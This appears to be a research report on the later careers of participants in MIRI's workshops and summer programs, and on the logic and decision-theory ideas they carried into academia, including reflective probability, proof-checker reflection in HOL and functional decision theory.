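MIRI's later workshop lists give at least one more affiliation for 16 of the remaining 24 participants. The table shows the last one listed for each. Most of these entries are about ten years old, and many of the people have surely moved since.

| Person | Affiliation in 2013 | Last affiliation on MIRI's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mihály Bárász | Google | Google, 2014 |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | OpenAI, 2017 |
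| Wei Dai | Independent | Independent, 2017 |
| Abram Demski | USC | MIRI, 2017 |
| Benya Fallenstein | Bristol | MIRI, 2016 |
| Cameron Freer | MIT | Gamalon and Borelian, 2016 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Google | Google, 2016 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Wisconsin, then Quixey | MIRI, 2017 |
| Jonathan Lee | Cambridge | Cambridge, 2015 |
| Michele Reilly | Independent | Turing Inc., 2015 |
| Nate Soares | Google | MIRI, 2016 |
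| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford | Google, 2016 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | MIT and Stanford | Stanford, 2017 |
| Jessica Taylor | Stanford | Independent, 2017 |
| Qiaochu Yuan | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley, 2014 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | MIRI, 2016 |

The lists have nothing after 2013 for the remaining eight participants: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, who were both at Oxford; Vladimir Slepnev and Wojtek Moczydlowski, both at Google; Nate Ackerman of Harvard; Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory; Gary Drescher, who was independent; and Baez.

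The later lists are most useful for tracking MIRI's own hiring. At the end of 2013, Muehlhauser expected to hire two of that year's participants, probably Soares and Fallenstein, within six months. One of the two was waiting for a visa. By May 2015, MIRI listed both as its researchers, along with LaVictoire, who had left the University of Wisconsin for the software company Quixey in 2013. Taylor and Critch had joined by August 2016, and Demski by November 2017.

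Six of the 34 participants other than Yudkowsky worked at MIRI at some point in the next four years, two more than are known to have become faculty members. MIRI held the workshops partly to find staff, and the workshops seem to have served that purpose fairly well. Two of the six had left MIRI by November 2017, when the archive lists Taylor as independent and Critch at Berkeley.

### The tally

The next table counts each of the 35 participants once. The middle column covers the 11 people with fuller histories, and the right-hand column covers the 16 whose last known position comes from MIRI's lists.

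| Latest known position | Fuller histories | MIRI's lists, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| New faculty post | 4 | 0 |
| Academic who already had a post | 3 | 0 |
| University, rank unknown | 0 | 3 |
| AI company or laboratory | 3 | 1 |
| Google or a smaller company | 0 | 5 |
| Nonprofit | 1 | 5 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **16** |
| Not traced after 2013 | 8 | |

Of the seven participants with new doctorates, four are now faculty members, two were last known to be at AI companies, and one runs a nonprofit.

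Between seven and 20 participants have earned a doctorate since the end of 2013. Four of the 11 people with fuller histories already had one by then, so the other 11 people who had doctorates must be among the remaining 24. That leaves 13 people who may or may not have earned one since. Christiano, for example, was a doctoral student at the time, and if he finished, the minimum rises to eight.

The number of new faculty members could rise too. If either Shpitser or Wheeler was not faculty in 2013 by Muehlhauser's definition, that person entered a faculty post later and becomes the fifth. Some of the 24 may also have become faculty, particularly those who were still at universities when MIRI last listed them. Four out of 31 or 32 participants, about one in eight, are known to have entered a faculty post after attending.

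## What became of the summer fellows and later workshop participants?

Nobody can calculate a similar fraction for the summer fellows, because MIRI and CFAR apparently never published a full list of them. The summer program had about 100 places between 2015 and 2019, but public sources name only about 25 fellows. One of them, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, is now an assistant professor. Another, Joar Skalse, has a doctorate, which he almost certainly started after his summer with MIRI.

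MIRI published participants' names for most of its research workshops after 2014. At least 66 people on those lists were new, and many already worked or studied at a university. One newcomer, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, has since got his first faculty post. All these numbers are minimums, and too many careers are unknown for a fair comparison with the four new faculty members from 2013.

### Who the fellows were

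The estimate of 100 places is rough. It uses the organisers' minimum of 14 for 2015 and, for 2019, the 20 or so non-staff participants who published something on the program's writing day. A few people came more than once, so the number of individuals is a little lower.

The two writing days are the best source of names, once staff and visitors are excluded. Pace's 2018 list has 21 accounts, not counting Garrabrant, Demski and Filan. The 2019 list has 25, but five probably weren't fellows: Pace, Garrabrant, Demski, Carl Shulman (who appears only as Pace's co-author on a question) and one person whose post MIRI's newsletter credited to its staff and interns.

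That leaves 20 accounts for 2019. Evan Hubinger wrote posts in both years, so the two lists contain 40 different fellows' accounts. Twenty belong to people who write under their full names or have publicly linked the account to themselves. The rest use first names or pseudonyms, so counting their careers would expose people who may prefer to stay anonymous.

Most of MIRI's other 2018 interns probably belong on the list too. All six of that summer's interns attended the program, and CHAI (2018) lists seven MIRI participants at a joint workshop for interns a week later. Three of the seven, Hubinger, Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen, had posted on the writing day under accounts that identify them. The other four were Alex Appel, Daniel Demski, David Simmons and Alex Zhu.

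The only names of 2015 fellows come from people's own accounts. CFAR's case studies (2017) describe three fellows from that year: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Eric Bruylant and Garrabrant, who was not yet on MIRI's staff.

There is nothing comparable for 2016 and 2017, which had 34 places between them. The 2017 program took up most of September, according to a retrospective by CFAR (2017). Many American universities are already teaching by then, so the timing probably kept some students away. CFAR had run the first two programs at MIRI's request but ran this one mainly to improve its own teaching, though MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still counts it as a joint program.

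These sources overrepresent people who stayed close to AI safety. Fellows who still post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum have public profiles there, often with a short biography, and some of the careers below are known partly from these profiles. Someone who wrote one post in 2018 and then went into banking or number theory is much harder to trace.

CFAR's figures have a similar bias. It surveyed its alumni in 2016 and 2017, by which time all its programs had produced 894, and about half did not reply. From the replies and a few conversations, CFAR counted 159 people who seemed likely to do more good because of their contact with it. It sorted them by type of work, with separate groups for AI safety, community organising and donations, but none for academic careers. A fellow who became a professor of topology probably would not count as a success, though someone who gave an extra $5,000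 to effective charities could.

In the same analysis, CFAR rated each person's gain from 0.1 to 10 and calculated that its AI-focused programs, including the summer fellows program, had led to about 3.3 times as much gain per participant as its ordinary workshops. But CFAR warned that its programs may not have caused such differences, since enthusiastic people may both attend more events and achieve more afterwards. It also profiled 22 of its most successful alumni, 12 of whom worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus.

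### Fellows in universities

Herrmann took part in the 2018 program and published the post "Choosing to Choose?" on its writing day. On his forum profile, he describes himself as an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and as a decision theorist, philosopher of AI and formal epistemologist (someone who studies rational belief mathematically). The fellows had crash courses in closely related subjects, so he has stayed close to what MIRI taught.

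It is much less clear whether the program led Herrmann there. His profile doesn't mention the program, though it does mention a fellowship with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The profile also gives no date for his doctorate, so he may already have been a doctoral student in July 2018.

Skalse was at the same program and finished his doctorate in computer science at Oxford in 2025, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*. He probably started around 2021, given the usual length of a British doctorate. While at Oxford he was a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's partner in the 2016 colloquium. He then ran Deducto, a startup he had co-founded, and is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety at King's.

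Skalse's summer at MIRI is also plausibly linked to his doctorate. Hubinger, a MIRI intern in 2018, says on his résumé that he came up with the idea for "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" during a MIRI internship and organised a group to write it. Skalse joined the group, as did Chris van Merwijk and Vladimir Mikulik, another 2018 fellow. MIRI was releasing the paper in instalments by May 2019, probably before Skalse started at Oxford, and he still lists it among the highlights of his work.

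A substantial paper with experienced co-authors strengthens a doctoral application. Skalse might well have gone to Oxford without one, but his route from the program through a joint project to a doctorate is the best documented among the fellows.

Vojtěch Kovařík had already published research when he attended the program in 2019. His page in a computer science bibliography, *Vojtech Kovarík*, lists at least 18 publications, the earliest from 2013. He has a doctorate from Charles University in Prague, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. His forum profile, VojtaKovarik, gives his original background as mathematics and the theory of games in which players lack some of the relevant information, as in poker.

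Kovařík now works on AI alignment, and much of his work uses game theory. His list of papers, *Research*, includes one on testing AI systems that may behave strategically, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. So he seems to have changed subjects within research rather than entered it. The program may have encouraged the change, but he must have been interested in alignment already to spend two weeks of his summer on it. His current post is uncertain, since the bibliography lists him at the Czech Technical University in Prague and PhilPeople lists him in Pittsburgh.

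The later careers of four other fellows who wrote under their own names remain untraced. Eric Langlois and Max Kanwal posted in 2018, and Hjalmar Wijk and Guillaume Corlouer in 2019. Langlois's post was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it, and readers voted it one of the best by any fellow in 2018.

### Fellows who chose other work

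The three 2015 fellows CFAR described all took jobs outside universities, two of them at MIRI. CFAR chose to write about alumni whose work related to existential risk (risks to humanity's survival), so it would probably have left out a fellow who returned to an ordinary academic career.

Garrabrant was already a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA, with a year left, and was deciding between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the program he chose MIRI, finished his doctorate in five months, and started work there in December 2015. CFAR also recorded his guess that without the program he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc.

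Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley. He had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute to AI safety, but the program convinced him that he could start at once. He began working with MIRI while still a student, and MIRI hired him in 2017.

Neither of them needed the program to get into a doctorate. Garrabrant ended his doctorate and left academia sooner because of the program.

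Bruylant came with a strong interest in AI safety and many ambitious plans. While he was in California for the program, a founder of Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complicated subjects, told him about the company. He joined in 2016 to build its user community. He credited the program with giving him useful skills and contacts, and thought he probably would not have changed in this way without it.

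Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote two posts during the 2019 writing day, is probably the best-known former fellow. He later worked at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, and became a prominent critic of how fast companies are developing AI.

### Newcomers at the later workshops

The workshop lists for 2015 to 2018 are more complete than any available record of the fellows, but they also have gaps. The faulty copy of MIRI's archive repeats November's ten names under April 2017. All ten had appeared on earlier lists, so a count based on this copy omits any newcomers in April but doesn't include false ones.

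MIRI said more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended the 2016 colloquium, but it did not name most of them either.

Even with these gaps, 66 people appear for the first time between 2015 and 2018. Of these, 35 came to the six introductory workshops of 2015, and 22 of the 35 gave a university or college as their affiliation. Of the 20 who first appear in 2016 and 2017, eight did, and many of the others came from Google or smaller technology companies. The remaining 11 first appear at the interns' weekend in July 2018. The later workshops therefore brought in more people from industry than the introductory ones, though the colloquium's full list would change this picture if it were available, since most of the institutions represented there were universities.

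The table tracks 11 of these newcomers. The archive rarely gives a person's rank, so some entries show only where the person was working or studying.

| Person | First listed | Position or affiliation then | Latest position traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Gross | June 2015 | MIT | MIT (in 2016) |
| Victoria Krakovna | June 2015 | Doctoral student, Harvard | Safety researcher, DeepMind (in 2019) |
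| Siddharth Bhaskar | June 2015 | UCLA | Not traced |
| Justin Brody | June 2015 | Goucher College | Not traced |
| Holger Dell | August 2015 | Saarland University | Not traced |
| Owain Evans | August 2015 | MIT | Director, Truthful AI; affiliate, CHAI |
| Ben Levinstein | August 2015 | Oxford, probably a postdoc | Associate professor, Illinois |
| Daniel Filan | August 2016 | UC Berkeley | Researcher, CHAI (in 2018) |
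| Michael Dennis | March 2017 | UC Berkeley | Not traced |
| Lawrence Chan | July 2018 | Intern, CHAI | Not traced |
| Alex Turner | July 2018 | Intern, CHAI | Researcher, Google DeepMind |

Nine of the 11 were at a university or college when they first attended, and Chan and Turner were interns in a university research group. Gross, Bhaskar, Filan and Dennis were probably doctoral students. Brody was probably on the faculty at Goucher, since it is mainly an undergraduate college. None of the 11 is known to have entered a doctoral program after attending, though Chan or Turner may have.

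Levinstein has had the most conventional academic career of those whose later work is known. He attended the last workshop of 2015, on decision theory. He held postdoctoral posts at Oxford, Bristol and Rutgers, and is now an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He works on epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of machine learning, and has recently concentrated on AI alignment, with grants from the Mellon Foundation and Open Philanthropy. He was already qualified for a faculty job when he met MIRI's researchers, so any influence the workshop had was more likely to be on his choice of subject than on his job prospects.

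Dell attended the same workshop and later collaborated with people he met there. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits him, Garrabrant and three others with results on logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Two of those three, Patrick LaVictoire and Jonathan Lee, had also attended the workshop. However, MIRI described the results as "formally unpublished", and hiring committees give little credit for unpublished work.

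Evans also attended, and returned for the 2016 colloquium, where he helped develop simple simulated environments for studying safety problems in learning systems. He now directs Truthful AI, an independent research group in Berkeley, and keeps a university connection as an affiliate researcher at CHAI.

Krakovna was a doctoral student at Harvard when she attended her first MIRI workshop in June 2015. She attended again in August 2016, and by January 2017 she was on DeepMind's safety team. Her case shows how easily a reader of an attendee list could credit MIRI for someone else's influence, because the dates alone might suggest that the workshops led to the job.

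Her own account, in CFAR's case studies, doesn't mention MIRI's workshops. It begins in 2011, when she attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops and moved to Boston for her doctorate. There she joined a group interested in reasoning and the risks of AI, and through it met two of the people with whom she later founded the Future of Life Institute. She got to know DeepMind's leaders at the institute's conference in January 2015, five months before her first MIRI workshop, and this eventually led to her job at DeepMind. She also thought that ways of thinking she had practised at CFAR had helped her change projects and supervisors in her fourth year, and so finish her doctorate at least a year sooner. DeepMind would not have given her a research post without the doctorate.

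Krakovna was one of several people who had been to MIRI's events and were at DeepMind by 2019. That September, MIRI's newsletter linked to an article she had written with Ramana Kumar, who had attended the 2013 workshops. The newsletter also listed a new DeepMind paper by Kumar, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Everitt was at the Australian National University when he attended the 2016 colloquium.

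Chan and Turner had the least contact with MIRI of anyone in the table. They were CHAI interns at Berkeley and met MIRI's interns at the weekend workshop in July 2018. They probably belonged to the groups described in CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), whose members each spent a semester on their own research project. A doctoral student guided each intern from the project's start to publication.

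Turner had already shared first place with Garrabrant and Demski in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for writing on AI safety. He now works at Google DeepMind and supervises newcomers himself. One of them, Evžen Wybitul, worked under him in the MATS training program and helped invent a method for confining knowledge to particular parts of a neural network, according to his profile from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

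## Which ideas did attendees take into logic and philosophy?

MIRI's clearest contribution to academic philosophy is functional decision theory. The philosopher Ben Levinstein attended a MIRI workshop in 2015 and later helped get the theory into a leading philosophy journal. Other attendees took less from MIRI. Catrin Campbell-Moore got her doctoral topic from her supervisor, and Ramana Kumar applied tools from Cambridge to a problem that MIRI had posed. Daniel Herrmann worked on a question from MIRI's researchers, but used a philosophical theory that dates from the 1960s.

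These judgements rest mostly on citations, acknowledgments and what the researchers wrote about their own work. This evidence is imperfect because people thank colleagues out of politeness and forget where they first heard an idea.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", the paper that led MIRI to hold workshops, starts from Tarski's theorem. If a language could pick out exactly its own true sentences, anyone could construct a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Logicians usually avoid this contradiction by discussing a language's truths only in a richer language, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) includes an excerpt in which the four authors object that the second approach leaves a great many useful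 statements undefined, along with the paradoxes, for a system that reasons about itself.

They instead replaced truth with probability. Nate Soares explained the construction in his *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*. They spread a total weight of 1 over all the possible interpretations of a language, each of which makes every sentence either true or false. The probability P(φ) of a sentence φ is the total weight of the interpretations in which φ is true. They then added a symbol for P to the language, so that its sentences could mention probabilities, including their own.

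The system cannot meet the ideal of describing its own probabilities perfectly. To do so, it would have to assign probability 1 to "P(φ) lies between a and b" exactly when that statement is true. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the system must assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the system also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", so that statement must be true, which is again a contradiction.

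The authors therefore kept only one direction, which they called the reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than p", for some p above 0 and no greater than 1. There are three cases:

- If P(G) is greater than p, the system is certain that it is greater. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, which is not greater than p.
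- If P(G) is less than p, the system is certain that it is less. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1, which is not less than p.
- So P(G) must equal p.

The last case causes no contradiction because the principle covers only ranges. The system is certain that P(G) lies within a thousandth of p, or a billionth, but it is never certain that P(G) is exactly p. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky gave the example of p = 0.3, where the system would assign about a 30% chance to P(G) being slightly under 0.3 and about a 70% chance to its being slightly over.

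The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each probability assignment has a set of assignments that describe it correctly, to within any margin. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly. But the proof gives no way to compute that assignment. The system also cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle, because a contradiction would follow.

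Later work by MIRI's circle tightened these limits in some ways and loosened them in others. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the system cannot give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle. But in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Sam Eisenstat and a co-author found an assignment of probabilities that a program can approach by revising its guesses, although nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. Yudkowsky had warned from the start that the original result did not remove the Löbian obstacle.

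The central idea came from Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano brought it to the workshop and the group spent the week proving that version after version would fail. By his account, a promising version emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Abram Demski had explored a similar idea in 2009, in an online discussion titled *self-referential probability theory*, but he did not have this theorem.

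The paper soon reached academic logicians. John Baez commented on the draft, and Christiano presented the paper in Harvard's logic series in October 2013, as MIRI announced at the time. One online reader noticed that a missing symbol made the draft's main theorem trivial, because it covered only sentences that do not mention P. The authors corrected the error.

Philosophers have since cited MIRI's paper, partly for what it rules out. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb looked for the basic laws of a probability that can apply to statements about itself. They cite MIRI's paper when they observe that certain natural additions to their axioms quickly produce contradictions. One such addition is that anyone who is certain of something is also certain of being certain. Leitgeb visited a 2013 workshop for a day, but he had already published on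 this kind of probability in 2012, so MIRI's paper was one source in an existing discussion. In 2022 the three still described the search for basic axioms as "wide open".

### Learning general laws from examples

At the July 2013 workshop, Will Sawin and Demski studied how well a computable method can learn mathematical laws from examples. The simplest laws, which logicians call Π1 statements, have the form "every number n passes this test", where a computer can run the test on any given n. One example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Π2 statements are one step more complex and have the form "for every m there is an n such that the pair passes this test". An example is "beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2". A single counterexample refutes a Π1 statement, but checking pairs one at a time can never refute a Π2 statement, because the right n might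 still turn up.

Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable method's probabilities for true Π1 statements approach 1 as examples accumulate, and the method meets some plausible coherence conditions, it will give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements. The requirement on Π1 statements seems reasonable in itself. Their abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

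If a Π2 statement is false, there is some m for which every n fails the test. The claim that every n fails for that m is a true Π1 statement, so the method's probability for it rises to one, and its probability for the false Π2 statement falls to zero.

Now suppose that the probability of every true Π2 statement ended up above zero. A Π2 statement would then be true exactly when its probability stays above some fixed positive number from some point on. Since the method is computable, this condition has the form "there is something such that, for everything, a checkable relation holds". A Π2 statement has "for everything" and "there is something" in the opposite order, and a standard theorem of logic shows that no condition of the first form picks out exactly the true Π2 statements. So at least one true Π2 statement must end up with probability zero.

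The method becomes certain that such a statement is false, even though it is true. Anyone designing a reasoner of this kind therefore has to give something up, for example by letting it stay uncertain about some Π1 statements however many examples it sees.

The workshop seems to have produced this result, since it came from that month's discussions, but Demski had already written about the subject in a 2012 paper, "Logical Prior Probability". The result also did not reach universities quickly. Sawin and Demski wrote it up in July 2013, but MIRI did not release their report until December 2014.

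Philosophers have reached a related problem from much older work. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) begin with two demands that Hilary Putnam made of any logic of scientific learning. It should be able to express the hypotheses of science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable by a machine. They show that these demands conflict. Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework, for example, fails the second, because Tarski's theorem makes its probabilities undefinable in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues tried basing the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true. The resulting probabilities are definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

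### Campbell-Moore's thesis

Campbell-Moore's doctorate is so close to the 2012 result that readers could easily credit MIRI with her subject. She opens her thesis with a case like the sentence G. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is very bad at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. At 70% confidence, for example, she will not get it, and at 20% she will. Under the reflection principle, her probability would be exactly 1/2, and she could not tell which side of 1/2 it was on.

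The difficulty comes from combining the laws of probability with introspection, the principle that someone who assigns a statement probability x is certain that they do. Campbell-Moore describes how Christiano and his co-authors kept the laws of probability and weakened introspection so that it holds only for ranges of probability. She calls their result interesting but instead reformulates introspection using a separate notion of truth.

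She developed several such systems. One adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Its drawback is that even "λ or not λ" does not get probability 1 if λ is the liar sentence. Another system keeps classical logic and the usual laws of probability, but produces an endless sequence of revised probabilities, none of which is obviously correct. A third uses sets of probability functions.

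In her preface, Campbell-Moore writes that Leitgeb, her supervisor, gave her "the original idea and motivation" for the project. Gregory Wheeler is the only other workshop participant she thanks by name, as a member of a reading group in Munich. She had probably read the MIRI draft by June 2013, five months before she attended a workshop, since the reference list in her 2015 article on the subject gives June 2013 as the date of access. The draft gave her an alternative to compare with her own approach, but the topic was already hers and Leitgeb's.

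If anything, her work later influenced MIRI's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), one of MIRI's papers on logical induction, cites her 2015 article. Philosophers have also continued to work on the topic. In a Leeds doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argued that a rational person should suspend judgement about such sentences instead of looking for the right probability to assign them.

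### From the December reports to a proof checker

Most of the seven reports from MIRI's December 2013 workshop deal with self-trusting reasoners and related puzzles. Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox" is about an agent that trusts its future selves too readily. It has to press a button at some point, but it can always prove that a later version of itself will press it, so it never does. Benya Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each proving the next consistent. An agent with such a sequence could keep handing over to weaker successors indefinitely. She also wrote about the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent that reasons wrongly about its own choices takes five dollars when it could have had ten.

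Only one of the seven was written by a future professor, the topologist Jeremy Hahn. It was about scientific induction in Christiano's framework, a subject his later papers do not pursue.

Nik Weaver's paper "Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness" took up a problem that came from MIRI, but he had found the problem by reading, before the workshop. He had already written a reply to a MIRI paper on tiling agents when he arrived, and he gave a tutorial on it on the first day.

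Fallenstein's third report was about "parametric polymorphism", one of several proposals for getting around the Löbian obstacle. Two years later, she and Kumar built a related technique into a working proof checker, using HOL (higher-order logic), a formal language in which computers can check proofs. Kumar had already worked on HOL with Arthan and colleagues. Their paper *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* describes HOL within HOL itself and gives a machine-checked proof that its rules are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true in every model of HOL.

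Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wanted the system to go further and accept the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, HOL cannot prove this about itself in general. They therefore added an assumption, the existence of a "large cardinal", which is an infinite size so great that ordinary set theory cannot prove that anything has it. The argument then has three steps:

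1. Use the large cardinal to build a model of HOL inside HOL.
2. Apply the earlier soundness theorem. If φ is provable, it is true in this model.
3. Show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so that φ is simply true.

The third step takes the most work because φ may contain user-defined terms. The authors wrote a program that produces the required proof for each new φ, so they called the method "proof-producing".

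This did not remove the Löbian obstacle. The stronger system, with the large cardinal, can prove that plain HOL is sound, but it cannot prove the same of another system as strong as itself. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a technique meant for systems that may replace themselves, but to do so they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which they could not prove exists.

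In this collaboration, MIRI supplied the question and Fallenstein's earlier work on it, and Kumar supplied the formal description of HOL and the skill to extend it. By December 2015 he was both a MIRI research associate and a Cambridge researcher (MIRI's *New paper* (2015)).

### Cheating Death in Damascus

In March 2017 Levinstein and Soares released a paper making the philosophical case for functional decision theory, which MIRI's *New paper* (2017) called "MIRI's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory".

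The two leading decision theories in philosophy are evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential agent chooses the act it would most prefer to learn it had chosen. A causal agent chooses the act that would cause the best results, given how likely it thinks each state of the world is. Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that both theories fail in some cases.

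The title refers to an old puzzle. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted your choice, almost infallibly, and will be waiting in the city you choose. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to you and the journey is worth −1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 0 | 1,000 |
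| You flee | 999 | −1 |

Causal decision theory gives no stable advice here. If q is your probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth 999q − (1 − q), or 1,000q − 1. Fleeing is therefore better when q is above 0.5005. If you expect to stay, q is close to 1, so you should flee, but once you expect to flee, q is close to 0, so you should stay.

Under functional decision theory, you instead ask which output of your decision procedure would lead to the best result. Death predicted your choice by working out what that procedure would do. If its output is "stay", Death will be in Damascus and you get 0. If it is "flee", he will be in Aleppo and you get −1. You should therefore stay and save yourself the journey. Soares and Levinstein call the link between your choice and Death's prediction "subjunctive dependence". Two processes that compute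 the same function must give the same answer, even when neither affects the other, as two calculators do.

An evidential agent would also stay, because learning that it had fled would be slightly worse news. The theories lead to different choices in a case called XOR blackmail, which MIRI described as isolating the weakness of evidential decision theory. You have heard that your house may have termites, which would cost you a million dollars. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either you have termites or you will pay, but not both.

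If you receive the letter and pay, you can infer that you have no termites. An evidential agent pays because doing so would be excellent news. But paying cannot get rid of termites. People who would pay have termites just as often as everyone else, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they have no termites and the letter arrives. Functional and causal agents both refuse to pay.

Soares and Levinstein presented their paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. A revised version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. No other idea in this section went so directly from MIRI into a major philosophy journal. Levinstein has continued to work on these questions. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) includes functional decision theory among the rivals that agree with evidential decision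 theory about Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares had more trouble with a paper they wrote without an academic co-author. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a journal and recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but it had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he complained that the paper's approach made it hard for academic philosophers to take up the theory and, separately, that the theory was wrong. Levinstein's training may well have helped with the first problem, although the two papers also differed in other ways.

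The main philosophical objection to functional decision theory is that it sometimes implies you should choose an act you know is worse for you. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and you can see the million dollars. You leave with $1,001,000 if you take both boxes and $1,000,000 if you take only the one with the million. Under the theory, you should take only that one, because people whose decision procedure has that output are the ones who find the million. Critics answer that this explains why it is good to be such a person, but not why you should leave $1,000 behind now. They argue that when you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you most.

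Defenders reply that people who live by this rule miss out on good bets. Suppose an accurate predictor offers to flip a fair coin, paying you $2 if you win and asking for $1 if you lose. Either of you can refuse to pay afterwards, and the predictor pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. Once you have lost, you know you are better off keeping your dollar. But if you are someone who would keep it, the predictor won't pay you when you win, so the bet is worth nothing to you. It is worth 50 cents on average to someone who would pay.

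The critics and defenders disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should assess single acts, given what the agent now knows, or whole policies. The critics have the better argument on the first view, and the defenders on the second. Many causal decision theorists also reject the starting point, because they do not accept that unstable advice in a case like Damascus is a fault in their theory.

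The theory has another difficulty, independent of this dispute. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so its output for a given problem is fixed. To compare options, a functional agent has to consider what would happen if that output were different, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. There is no generally accepted way to answer such questions.

### Herrmann and embedded agency

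Herrmann's dissertation brought embedded agency into academic decision theory. Demski and Scott Garrabrant had reorganised MIRI's agenda around this problem in 2018. Herrmann was already on an academic path when he took part in that year's summer program. When he finished in 2023, he thanked his supervisor at UC Irvine, Simon Huttegger, for six years of support, so he must have started there in about 2017.

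In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) asks how an agent can see itself both as part of nature and as something that makes choices. His first chapter sets two requirements for a theory that allows this. "Richness" requires the theory to represent everything the agent reasons about, including the agent itself, and "austerity" requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

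Leonard Savage's theory, still the standard one in economics, meets neither requirement. It separates states of the world, outcomes, and acts, and treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent has probabilities for states but none for its own acts, so the theory is not rich enough. The agent also has to rank every possible act. Ten states and ten outcomes give ten billion acts, including absurd ones such as "nuclear war if it rains tomorrow, and peace if it does not". To take that act seriously, the agent would have to abandon most of what it believes about the causes of war, so the theory is not austere either.

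Herrmann prefers the theory that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It has no separate categories. "It will rain" and "I will take the train" are both propositions, and the agent gives each of them a probability and a desirability. For two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

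If an agent gives a 20% probability to walking, which it values at 4, and a 60% probability to cycling, which it values at 10, then "I will walk or cycle" has a desirability of (0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 10) / 0.8, or 8.5. The agent's own acts need no special treatment, and the agent never has to rank anything it considers impossible.

Jeffrey's theory does not specify which propositions are up to the agent. In his second chapter, Herrmann addresses this with a condition he calls "desirability tracking". Roughly, an agent sees itself as controlling a matter if the probability it gives each possibility follows how much it wants that possibility. You think you control whether you pick up a pen because you expect to pick it up if you want to, but your expectations about rain do not follow your wishes, so you do not think you control the weather.

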